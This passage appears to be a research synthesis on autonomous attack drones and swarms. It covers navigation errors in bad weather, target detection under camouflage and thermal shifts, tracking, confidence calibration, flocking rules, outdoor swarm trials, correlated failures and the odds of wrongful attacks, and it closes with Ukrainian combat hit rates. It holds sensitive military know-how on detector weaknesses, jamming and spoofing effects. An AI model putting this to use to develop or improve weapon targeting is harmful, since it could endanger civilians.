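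Bad weather affects matching much more than a compass error does. In *ReLATE*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained software on clear pictures, then tested it with 27 kinds of simulated damage to the drone's view, from motion blur to snow. Given a drone picture, the software had to choose the right satellite picture from a collection. It did so 95 per cent of the time when the view was clear, 88 per cent when the damage was mild and 50 per cent when it was severe. Averaged over three levels of severity, it was right 88 per cent of the time in fog, 61 per cent in rain, and 36 per cent in fog, rain and snow together.

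Simulated darkness had little effect on accuracy, which was 91 per cent, but darkened daytime images are probably easier than images taken at night. *ScalLoc* (2026) treats ordinary cameras as unreliable for this purpose at night and matches thermal images to satellite maps instead.

Drift grows gradually, but a wrong match can move the position estimate a long way at once. *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* (2026) reports that in fog, snow or glare, existing methods often chose a place that looked right but wasn't. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the error was 649 metres. Software can reject a match that is too far from where odometry puts the drone, but this check rules out fewer wrong places the longer the drone has drifted.

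A navigation error of 10 metres hardly matters if a pilot will choose the target when the drone arrives. It matters more if the drone selects the target, because a rule that confines its attacks to a certain area works only if the drone can correctly determine whether it is inside that area.

### Finding, naming and following a target

Target recognition combines detection and classification, which work on single frames, with tracking, which links the results from one frame to the next.

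A typical detector passes the picture through many layers of filters. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The network then draws boxes around possible objects, gives each a class and a confidence score, and discards those that score below a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more real vehicles but also produces more false positives.

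Fog weakens the edges that the filters respond to, and at night camera noise creates false ones. Branches or a wall can hide the barrel that distinguishes a howitzer from a truck. A dusty vehicle on a dirt road may have hardly any visible outline. All these conditions tend to make the detector miss objects, whereas an unfamiliar object can cause a false detection. A network that has learned only tanks, trucks and artillery may ignore a combine harvester or label it as whichever of the three it most resembles.

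Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects it finds. A box is correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box meets a set threshold. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

To calculate average precision for one class, researchers rank the detector's boxes from most to least confident. Suppose the test pictures contain three T-90 tanks. The first box on the list is right, the second is wrong, the third is right, and the detector never finds the last tank. Precision is 1 at the first tank found and 2/3 at the second, and the missing tank counts as 0:

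average precision = (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.56

The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes. The strict version also averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50 to 95 per cent. Researchers often multiply the result by 100, so that a perfect detector scores 100. The detector in this example scored 56 but found two out of three vehicles, so the score is not the percentage of vehicles found.

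### What camouflage does to a detector

A team led by the Dutch research institute TNO used the strict version of this score to measure the effect of camouflage (Stein, Eker and colleagues, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, September 2026). The team trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes, and tested it on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles from public websites. Of these, 93 showed vehicles under foliage, 141 under netting, and 69 under multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it.

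The team had no large set of pictures of camouflaged vehicles to train on, so they used an image-editing model to add camouflage to 1,080 existing pictures. They repeated the real pictures until these made up three quarters of the training data. The score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering 44 per cent of the loss, and the score on uncamouflaged vehicles hardly changed.

| Added to the real training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
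|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars over the pictures | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Synthetic camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Synthetic camouflage, editing model trained on real examples | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

(The score for all camouflage can be lower than the scores for all three types, because mAP ranks every detection in a test set together.)

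Training with black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, gained 5.8 points, compared with 13.1 for synthetic camouflage. Much of the benefit of synthetic camouflage therefore seems to come from teaching the detector to recognise partly hidden vehicles. Foliage and netting may have reduced its performance most before this training because they break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral camouflage mainly changes the surface.

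Synthetic camouflage lowered the score for the multi-spectral type, probably because the editing model had been trained on few examples and rendered it poorly. After the team trained the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures, the score rose slightly above its starting point. It reached 79.8 when edited pictures made up half the training material, but the score for all camouflage dropped to 64.9. Scores varied by several points between repeated runs, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

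Adding more synthetic pictures eventually stopped helping. A detector trained only on edited pictures scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly worse than one trained without any camouflage. The score was 30.0 with pictures from a second editing model. Stein and colleagues think the detector learned to rely on traces of the editing that real pictures don't have.

The experiment is informative about camouflage but only loosely resembles a drone attack. Most of the test pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The hard part was telling similar types apart, such as one tank from another. The loss of accuracy could be larger for a drone several hundred metres away, which must also find the vehicle, but smaller if the drone only needs to recognise an armoured vehicle of any type.

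The test set was also small, covering only seven of the 15 classes, and only four of those with multi-spectral camouflage. Only one of the seven, the T-90, is a Russian design. The team tested only one detector and warns that the gains may not carry over to others. All 15 classes were military, so the scores don't measure how often the detector would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

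### Heat and darkness

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they work in the dark and can reveal some camouflaged vehicles. But a vehicle's appearance varies more in thermal images than in ordinary ones. It depends on whether the engine has been running, how the materials hold heat and what the weather was like earlier, so a truck can be warmer or cooler than the road it is on.

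In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, several members of the TNO team (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a thermal detector works in new surroundings. They trained it to find vehicles in three collections of drone images. It scored 63.3 on new pictures from those collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with similar views, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Most of the training pictures were taken from 80 metres or higher.

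Unfamiliarity accounts for only part of the drop to 25.6. When the team added real thermal pictures from the fifth collection to the training material, the score rose to 52.3, still well below 63.3, so that collection may be harder. The detector also apparently lacked experience of the new viewpoints and backgrounds, since ordinary photographs of the new surroundings, converted to grey, raised the score to 33.7 although they contained no thermal information. Synthetic thermal pictures made from the same photographs raised the score to between 37 and 41 with the best-performing model.

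Some published results on night and thermal vision are much weaker evidence. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, made their "thermal" pictures by recolouring ordinary ones according to brightness, so a tank with a hot engine would look the same as a cold one. They made "night vision" pictures by brightening grey versions and tinting them green, and trained a separate detector for each condition. The night-vision detector scored higher than the one for plain grey pictures, though tinting a picture adds no information. These results don't show how a detector trained on daytime pictures would perform at night.

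### Keeping hold of the right vehicle

The simplest trackers assume that an object moves very little between frames. They predict where the box around it should be and choose the new box that overlaps the prediction most. This works at 30 frames a second but not at low frame rates. If a camera with a 60-degree view turns by 30 degrees in a second, the picture shifts by a sixtieth of its width between frames at 30 frames a second. At five frames a second, it shifts by a tenth, which is more than the width of a distant truck. The old and new boxes no longer overlap, and the tracker may switch to a neighbouring vehicle.

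In *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and the Ukrainian Catholic University, studied vehicle tracking in real war footage. They collected 119 videos from social media, 86 per cent of them filmed in summer. Their tracker recognises a vehicle by its appearance and surroundings instead of relying on overlap between its positions in successive frames. The surroundings matter because two trucks of the same model can look almost identical from the air.

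Even so, the most accurate version of their tracker switched from one vehicle's identity to another's 471 times across the test videos. It scored about 57 out of 100 on a common measure of how consistently a tracker identifies each vehicle. Shrinking the pictures to an eighth of their width lowered the score only to 54, which suggests the tracker did not rely on fine detail. It had trouble recognising vehicles that had left the view for more than a couple of seconds.

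The system was built for reconnaissance, where computers on the ground process only some of the frames, so its error counts don't apply to a guidance system that uses every frame. But a guidance system can make the same kind of error. If smoke hides a truck in a convoy and the tracking box reappears on the next vehicle, the drone will attack a target nobody chose.

### A civilian parallel

Deminers also need detectors that can find small, partly hidden objects in places they were not trained on. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector to spot replicas of two types of landmine in pictures from Italy, then tested them in the United States. They used a more lenient form of mAP, which requires only 50 per cent overlap. All 35 did worse there than in Italy, some by far more than others.

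| Detector | Score in Italy | Score in the United States | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8 | 47.0 | 401 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 86.5 | 74.6 | 52 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0 | 79.9 | 22 |

YOLOv12-Small had the best Italian results but lost almost half its score abroad. The most robust detector was also the slowest. It processed 22 frames a second on a powerful data-centre chip, so it could not keep up with 30-frame-per-second video even there, let alone on a drone. Size did not fully explain robustness, because larger versions of the same detector often did no better than smaller ones. Still, most of the networks fast enough to suit a cheap drone performed poorly abroad.

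Many of the detectors lost more recall than precision. One found only 36 per cent of the American mines, but 98 per cent of its detections were right. Low recall is dangerous in demining, where a missed mine can kill someone. In a weapon, low recall would be safer than low precision, but this pattern may not carry over to weapons, partly because a road full of civilian trucks has more harmless lookalikes than a field with a few mines, which lowers precision.

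### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A detector would be much safer in new conditions if its confidence fell whenever its accuracy did. Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 detections made with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Suppose a detector is calibrated in summer, but in snow only 60 of 100 such detections are correct. Its confidence is then 30 points too high, and a rule such as "attack only above 90 per cent" permits four times as many mistakes per attack as in summer. Developers can rescale the confidence scores, but they need labelled pictures taken in snow to do so.

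Part of the problem is how many networks calculate confidence. They give each class a raw score z and convert the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = e^z(k) / [e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)]

With raw scores of 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for car, the network gives "tank" a probability of 94 per cent. It would do the same for a combine harvester that produced those scores. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes the network knows, so one class can get a high probability even when every raw score is low. Some networks have an extra class for "none of these", but they can learn it only from examples in their training data.

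The alternative is a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data. Almansour and Tonguz compared such checks in November 2026. The smallest of their three networks lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. On the harder of the two new collections, it lost about 14 percentage points, while the best network lost about 7.

For the smallest network, they measured how well each check separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The measure is the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect check would give 1. The network's own confidence gave 0.72, and the best check on single pictures gave 0.77. These checks took less than 4 milliseconds per picture, which is fast enough for live video, but they were not accurate enough to rely on.

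Checks on batches of pictures take longer to process, and the published processing times leave out the wait for the batch to fill:

total delay = pictures in the batch / frame rate + processing time

At 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres while it collects 16 pictures and 59 metres while it collects 64. One method worked well even with 16 pictures, while another needed many more. The results also varied with the network and the type of shift, so a check that works for one change of scenery may fail for another.

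Even a perfect check for unfamiliar scenes would not reliably tell a drone when its detector is wrong. The best network was still right about more than nine in ten of the unfamiliar pictures, so a drone that broke off whenever the scene looked new would abandon many attacks that it would have got right. The check could also miss errors in familiar scenes, because a tractor that the detector labels a tank might not make the scene look unusual.

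An enemy can try to make a detector miss a real target by using camouflage, or find a false one by using a decoy. Defending against both is difficult because lowering the confidence threshold helps the detector find hidden vehicles but also makes it accept more decoys. Experiments can measure a detector's response to a particular deception, but that doesn't establish how it will respond to a new one.

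### From test scores to failures in combat

Laboratory tests are most useful for comparing conditions and finding out why performance drops, because researchers can change one thing at a time. The TNO results are a good reason for developers to train on partly hidden vehicles, even if their own detector would lose 10 points to camouflage instead of 30.

These comparisons depend on the quality of the test data. In the first release of the landmine pictures, the American labels swapped the two types of mine. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and graded the same predictions again, the average score of one family of detectors rose from 10 to 35. The mistake had made these detectors seem to perform worse abroad than they did. Test pictures can also be too easy. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier mine detector that was 99.3 per cent accurate on a partly withheld test set but 71.5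 per cent accurate on one that the developers had withheld completely.

Even with a perfect test set, an army could not work out from a detector's score alone how often its attacks would fail. Suppose a detector misses camouflaged tanks in 30 per cent of test pictures, and a drone gets ten frames in which to spot one. If each frame is an independent chance, the drone will miss the tank in all ten about six times in a million. But if the detector fails because of the netting on certain tanks, it will miss those tanks in every frame, and the drone will miss 30 per cent of camouflaged tanks. The test score is the same in both cases. To calculate a combat failure rate, the army would also need to know how many enemy tanks are under netting, how often a pilot spots them before the software does, and how often the drone hits what it has locked on to. It can learn these things only from records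 of real attacks.

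## Flocks in theory, simulation and outdoor trials

A drone in a flock has to navigate and recognise objects like any other, and also respond to the drones around it. The usual argument for accepting this extra complexity is that a flock can lose some drones and still finish the job. Bjerknes and Winfield note in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* that researchers often make this claim but have seldom studied it systematically. Whether it is true depends on how many drones the task needs, whether they fail for separate reasons, and whether the failure is a missed target or an attack on the wrong one.

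### Reynolds's three rules

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer animation, published a way to make simulated birds fly as a flock without a leader. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close (separation), matches the speed and direction of those nearby (alignment) and steers towards the middle of its neighbours (cohesion). These rules use only information about nearby birds, so they can guide a flock of ten or a thousand.

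A simulated bird can have its neighbours' exact positions and turn at once, but a drone gets its information late and with errors, and it needs time to brake. If two drones drift too close together, each reacts late and flies too far away. Cohesion then pulls both back, again too late, and the swings can grow. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) warn that models which are stable in ideal simulations tend to oscillate quickly under real conditions.

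They rewrote the rules to allow for braking. For separation, a drone at distance r from a neighbour adds a velocity that points away from it:

separation speed = p · (r₀ − r) if r < r₀, and 0 otherwise

Here r₀ is the distance at which drones start to avoid each other, and p sets how strongly they do so. Alignment depends on stopping distance. A drone that decelerates at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to cancel a speed difference of v. If a is 4 metres per second squared, a difference of 8 metres per second takes 8 metres to cancel, and a difference of 16 takes 32. The software therefore allows large speed differences between distant drones but only small ones between close neighbours. Instead of cohesion, the team used virtual walls that turn the drones back at the edge of the flying area.

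The model has 11 adjustable numbers that affect one another. The team tuned them with an evolutionary search, in which a computer tries many combinations and keeps varying the best ones. Each search took 15,000 simulated flights. Even the best settings led to occasional collisions in repeated simulations, so the team strengthened the separation rule before flying real drones. Higher speeds made collisions harder to avoid. At 32 metres per second, with messages delayed by one second, the simulated flocks averaged about 3.5 collisions per run. The collisions disappeared when messages arrived sooner and the drones could communicate from far enough away.

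### Central control, radio and sight

To follow these rules, a drone has to know where its neighbours are, unless a central computer applies them for the whole group. In a light show, the operator usually programs every path before take-off. Companies had flown shows with more than 1,000 drones by 2018, but those drones did not need to react to one another. A central computer can also adjust the paths during the flight, but then the group depends on that computer and its radio links.

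Drones can instead broadcast their own positions. In the flock Vásárhelyi and colleagues built, each drone sent its position and velocity about 11 times a second, and nearby drones typically received 40 to 80 per cent of the messages. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 metres, and long gaps started to appear beyond 50 metres. This suits a flock because the nearest drones are the most likely to collide. During a gap, the software calculated the neighbour's position as if it had kept flying in a straight line.

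That assumption works for a second or so, but jamming can block messages from every neighbour for much longer. These drones also got their positions from satellites, whose signals electronic warfare can disrupt separately. If false satellite signals shift every drone's estimate by 50 metres in the same direction, the drones stay correctly spaced but the whole flock is in the wrong place. Drones with different errors may collide while calculating that they are far apart.

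Drones with cameras can flock without exchanging messages. In *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (2020), each drone found the others in its own camera images and shared no positions. The group stayed together without collisions while flying between points 10 metres apart. The drones came closest to one another near the corners of a square route, where they had to turn. *Decentralized Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Wildlife Monitoring* (Chahine, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of drones that identifies and follows large wild animals using one ordinary camera per drone and very little radio communication. Cameras still work when radio is jammed, but they fail in darkness and fog, and a drone cannot see a neighbour behind a tree.

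Many recent systems mix these methods. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), four drones flying outdoors located themselves with laser scanners but sent one another their planned paths by radio. Without the radio, each drone could still locate itself but would have to predict the others' movements.

### What researchers have flown outdoors

The best-known military demonstrations are several years old. In January 2017 the U.S. Department of Defense announced that 103 small drones called Perdix had flown in formation and adapted to one another. Vásárhelyi and colleagues could not assess the result because the department had published no details of how the drones communicated, made decisions or avoided collisions. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme, which worked towards groups of up to 250 air and ground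 robots to support infantry in cities. These projects show that armed forces have wanted flocks for years, but they provide little evidence of how often flocks fail. Scientists have flown smaller groups and published much more about them.

In 2018 Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 drones at a single height, so that none could avoid a collision by climbing. The flock moved at 4 to 8 metres per second inside a square area 200 to 260 metres wide, and some flights included virtual obstacles. It flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time without a collision. No two drones came closer than about 5 metres, although their satellite positioning was off by 2 to 3 metres.

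Several members of the same group later flew 100 drones to study traffic (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, 2023). Each drone had its own destination, so their paths crossed. This is harder than flocking in one respect, because drones that meet head-on approach each other much faster than drones flying the same way.

Unmapped obstacles are harder still. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild*, sent ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. ScienceAlert reported that the drones used depth cameras and onboard computers instead of satellite navigation. They still communicated with one another, according to DroneXL (2022). Enrica Soria, a roboticist who was not involved, told ScienceAlert's news agency that earlier flocks had flown either in open space or among obstacles mapped beforehand. She expected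 the next hard test to be cities, where people and vehicles move.

The most informative recent trial, described in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025), tested how a flock responds to a disturbance. In April 2025, the team flew ten drones in winds of about 20 kilometres an hour, with gusts up to 33. Each drone reacted to only two neighbours. The drones milled about in a loose cluster when the team set alignment to be weak, and flew in one direction when it was strong. The group was most sensitive to disturbance in a narrow range between these settings.

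The team then aimed an eleventh drone at the middle of the flock. The ten others turned or spread out, then lined up again within 5 to 6 seconds. Verdoucq and colleagues consider the sensitive range useful for reacting to threats, but note that it also makes a flock more vulnerable to measurement errors. Outdoors, the range began at roughly twice the alignment strength that their simulation had predicted, so a flock that engineers tuned only in simulation could behave quite differently in the air. When changing states, the flock took about 5 seconds to line up and 15 to loosen.

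Although each drone had its own control program, those programs ran through a ground station that sent new positions to the drones twice a second. The trial therefore shows that the rules work in wind, but not that the flock could keep flying without a central link. Most of the other trials also relied on some outside help or on radio:

| Year | Drones | Setting | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
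| 2018 | 30 | Open air, virtual walls and obstacles | Satellite positions, radio between drones |
| 2022 | 10 | Bamboo forest | Depth cameras, radio between drones |
| 2023 | 100 | Open air, crossing paths | Radio between drones |
| 2025 | 10 | Open air, wind, an intruding drone | Satellite positions accurate to 10 cm, ground station |
| 2025 | 6 | Dense forest, searching for people | Corrected satellite positions, a seventh drone as guide |
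| 2026 | 4 | Outdoors, with other drones as moving obstacles | Laser scanners, radio between drones |

*An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* reports the six-drone trial, in which the drones looked for people by their body heat. The guide drone led the group to an area, and the six then searched it by themselves.

None of these was a test against jamming or gunfire, and there were few flights. A flight of 30 drones counts as only one trial of the flock. Verdoucq and colleagues flew each scenario at least twice, but even ten flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. Evidence from the war, such as the combat missions of the Ukrainian company Swarmer or the reported group flights of Russia's V2U drones, comes from much harsher conditions but is far less detailed.

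### Sharing work and making up for losses

Flocking rules keep drones together, but the group also needs a way to divide the work. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulate one method for drones chasing targets that scatter in all directions. The software ranks the targets by urgency, then assigns the nearest drone to the first, the nearest remaining drone to the second, and so on. It repeats this process at every moment of the chase. This prevents two drones from chasing one target while another escapes, but only if every drone has the same information. Clark and colleagues assume perfect communication. If messages were missing, two drones could each calculate that they are the nearest to the same target.

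The simplest way for a flock to deal with the loss of a drone is to close the gap. Reynolds's rules do this without extra instructions, since each bird responds to whichever neighbours remain. In *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), a small group of drones surrounded a moving object and changed formation when one of them left. But closing the gap does not recover the lost drone's work. If it was searching the eastern quarter of an area, another drone has to search that quarter.

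Clark and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating underwater vehicles that search an area, return to base and sometimes get lost on the way. Each searched its own strip. In one version they could not communicate, so whatever a lost vehicle had seen was lost with it. In the other, neighbours exchanged findings where their strips met, and the survivors took over the missing vehicle's share. After millions of runs, the team found that the results depended mainly on one quantity:

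effective group size = (V · R / (λ · A)) · (N − 1)

N is the number of vehicles, V their speed, R their detection range, λ the rate at which each gets lost, and A the area they have to search. (Without communication, the last factor is N.) V/λ is the average distance a vehicle covers before it is lost, so the formula compares the area the whole group can search before its vehicles are lost with A.

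The group searched nearly everything once its effective size reached about 1 if its vehicles communicated, but needed an effective size of more than 10 if they didn't. By this formula, if vehicles can see 10 metres to each side and cover 10 kilometres on average before they are lost, 11 that communicate can search a square kilometre, while more than 100 would be needed without communication. No run included more than 20 vehicles, so the second number is an extrapolation. The benefit of communication is probably smaller in practice, because the simulated vehicles learned of each loss instantly.

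Jamming may rule out communication altogether. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) compares three plans for drones that have to survey a dangerous area and can report only by flying home. In one, each drone surveys a different part of the area, so every drone must return. If each of five drones has a 90 per cent chance of returning, all five return 59 per cent of the time. In another, every drone surveys the whole area, so only one has to return. The longer flights are more dangerous, but even if each drone's chance of returning falls to 50 per cent, at least one of the five returns 97 per cent of the time.

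The third plan starts like the first, then the survivors fly again to fill in whatever is missing. It did best in the team's simulations, though crews need time to recharge and reprogram the drones between flights. Single-use attack drones don't come back, so using this plan with them would require holding some in reserve and knowing which of the first group had failed.

### When more drones help

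In the search simulation, extra vehicles helped a great deal until the effective group size reached about 1, after which any more had almost nothing left to search. In simulated battles between two groups, the benefit came even more abruptly. Defenders achieved little until their number approached a threshold, and somewhat above it they destroyed nearly every attacker. The threshold was hard to foresee. When Clark and colleagues set 40 attackers against 40 defenders with identical weapons and flight performance, the attackers won. Only the attackers had a rule to fly around their opponents, so the defenders ended up chasing from behind.

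Adding drones may also cause problems because they can get in one another's way. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowding slowed down groups of robots gathering objects, though they did not find this in their own simulations. Vásárhelyi and colleagues describe a similar risk when a large flock reaches a wall. The drones behind press towards those in front, as people do in a crowd, and the gaps between them can become dangerously small.

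A larger group may also need different settings. In simulations by Verdoucq and colleagues, 20 drones needed an alignment rule about twice as strong as ten drones did to fly in equally good order. Successful trials with ten drones are therefore weak evidence of how 20 would fly with the same software. The operating envelope should include the number of drones as well as the weather and light.

All the scaling results depend on the models behind them. Clark and colleagues say they do not claim to have found universal laws. They leave lost and delayed messages, which are likely to matter most in war, to future work.

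### How far numbers make up for unreliable drones

Suppose a mission needs at least k drones out of N, and each works with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of success is the sum of the chances that exactly k drones work, exactly k + 1, and so on up to N:

P(success) = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i), for i from k to N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i drones out of N. If ten drones each work 80 per cent of the time and the mission needs at least six of them, the mission succeeds 96.7 per cent of the time, so the group is much more reliable than any single drone.

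The result depends on how reliable each drone is. If each works only half the time, at least six of ten work in 38 per cent of missions. If the flock and the number required both double, the figure falls to 25 per cent. The share of drones that work tends to be closer to the average in a larger flock, so a larger flock helps only if that average is higher than the share the mission needs.

The success rate also depends on the drones failing independently. If there is a separate 10 per cent chance of a shared failure that disables all ten, such as a software error that appears in fog, the mission succeeds only 0.9 × 96.7 = 87.0 per cent of the time. Sending more drones cannot raise the success rate above 90 per cent.

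Testing drones one at a time would not reveal this. With the shared failure included, each drone works 72 per cent of the time. If ten such drones failed independently, they would complete the mission 88 per cent of the time, nearly the same as before, but the chance that all ten fail would be about three in a million instead of 10 per cent. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to fly the drones together in many different conditions and record which failures coincide.

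Shared routes, like shared software, can cause drones to fail together. Gaiewski and colleagues point out that drones flying close together on the best route may all be lost at once, and that drones following one another along it give an enemy time to prepare. They therefore vary the routes, although most are then slightly worse than the best one. In their calculations, they multiply the drones' individual chances of survival, which is valid only if varying the routes makes the losses independent.

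### Half-broken members

The formula treats each drone as either working or no longer affecting the others. Bjerknes and Winfield tested what happens when a failed robot stays in the group and influences the others. They used ten small wheeled robots that moved together towards an infrared beacon. No single robot could sense the beacon's direction. The robots that could see its light kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in the shade, and this difference moved the group towards it. The method needed at least five robots.

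The team then made some robots fail completely. Others lost their motors but could still sense and signal, so their neighbours still treated them as part of the group. The table gives the average time over ten runs that the rest of the group took to leave the failed robots behind.

| Failure | Average time |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
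| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot without motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots without motors | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs where the group got through |

The group took about a minute longer when one robot failed completely and about nine minutes longer when one lost only its motors. The others drove around a dead robot like any other obstacle, but a robot without motors kept attracting them with its signals, and sometimes a healthy robot stayed behind with it. When two robots lost their motors, the group failed to reach the beacon in four of ten runs.

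Bjerknes and Winfield then applied this to larger groups. Larger groups moved more slowly and had further to go before the last robot was clear, so the time to escape was proportional to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. A group of 40 would need almost an hour. If each robot breaks down on average once in eight hours, between four and five of the 40 will fail in that time. In their model the group can cope with only four failures, so its reliability is about 0.5. The same formula gives about 0.97 for ten robots and almost zero for 100.

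These exact numbers apply to slow robots on a table, and the rule that a group can tolerate failures in 10 per cent of its members is an extrapolation from groups of ten. A dead drone also falls out of the sky, so it interferes with its neighbours less than a dead robot on the ground. The results for partial failures carry over better to drones. A drone that flies well but broadcasts a wrong position makes its neighbours steer around that position instead of the drone itself. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) repeats the conclusion that a group cannot rely on numbers alone and needs an active way to find and handle faulty members. That adds another detector with its own false positives, and if it is too sensitive, the flock will expel healthy drones.

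### One wrong attack is enough

For missed targets, a group can compensate for the failures of a few members. Nothing similar happens with attacks on the wrong object, because one drone that hits a civilian van has done so whatever the other nine do. Suppose each drone has a 2 per cent chance of attacking something wrongly during a mission. For ten independent drones, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 per cent. The same increase in numbers that makes the mission more likely to succeed makes a wrongful attack more likely too:

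| Drones | At least 60% work | The same, with a 10% shared failure | At least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.7% | 87.0% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 63.6% |

Reducing a ten-drone flock's chance of a wrongful attack to 1 per cent would require reducing each drone's chance to about 0.1 per cent. Supporting a claim of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

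Suppose the errors have a shared cause, so that the 2 per cent is the chance that a mission meets a situation in which the software makes every drone attack wrongly. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.2 per mission, but on average 98 missions in 100 have none, and in the other two all ten drones attack the wrong thing. An army that judges its drones by a short record would probably see no wrongful attacks.

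Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons, made this danger central to his 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Copies of a program will repeat the same error wherever the same circumstances occur, whereas soldiers differ even when they have the same training, so one person's misjudgement does not usually spread through an army. The damage from a program's error depends on how many weapons are running the program and how quickly people notice and stop them. A flock increases the number of weapons involved and leaves people less time to stop them, because it puts many copies into the same situation within seconds of one another.

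One way to reduce shared failures is to give the drones different software, but whether this helps depends on how many drones the mission needs. In the earlier example, ten drones had a 10 per cent chance of shared failure. If five of them carry a second model with its own 10 per cent chance, a mission that needs six drones fails if either model fails, and its chance of success falls from 87.0 to 78.3 per cent. If the mission needs only four drones, the five with a working model can often complete it alone, and the chance rises from 89.9 to 94.2 per cent. The benefit is clearer for wrongful attacks, because one model's error can affect at most five drones. A rule could also require two drones with different models to agree before either attacks.

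Both benefits disappear if the models make the same mistakes, which often happened with the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed. Different training pictures or a different kind of sensor would probably make the models' errors differ more than a second network of the same type would. An army that uses two models also has to test and update both.

Staged release is cheaper: the developer installs a new version on a few drones, watches the results and then extends it to the rest. If the new version fails in one attack out of ten, a trial of 29 attacks has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But the trial catches only errors that occur while it is running and that somebody notices. A version released in October may work well until the first snow, by which time every drone has it. An enemy who finds a weakness can also wait until the whole fleet has the new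 version before exploiting it.

Limiting the size of a group restricts the damage even if no one can predict what will go wrong. Ten drones that carry one charge each can make at most ten wrongful attacks. But the limit has to cover all the drones in the air with the same software, because ten groups of ten can make the same mistake as one group of 100. The limit works best if the groups go one after another and a person checks what each has hit before releasing the next. That takes time and gives up much of the surprise of a mass attack, which is one of the main reasons to use a flock.

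## What combat hit rates show

The most quoted figures on drones with onboard guidance come from CSIS's 2025 study of Ukraine. CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent when a pilot steers all the way and 70 to 80 per cent when software flies the final approach. It describes this as making a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

These figures come from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. CSIS does not cite flight logs. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the companies sell the software and some interviewees may have been repeating a number they had all heard.

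### The choice of baseline

According to CSIS, frontline operators put the success rate of most missions with small, cheap FPV drones at 10 to 15 per cent, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. The article *Engines of war* reports an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets. The table shows how far the software would outperform each group if it really succeeds 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

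| Pilots | Their success rate | Apparent gain from software |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap drones | 10–15% | 4.7 to 8 times |
| CSIS's headline comparison | 10–20% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| RUSI's estimate | 20–40% | 1.75 to 4 times |
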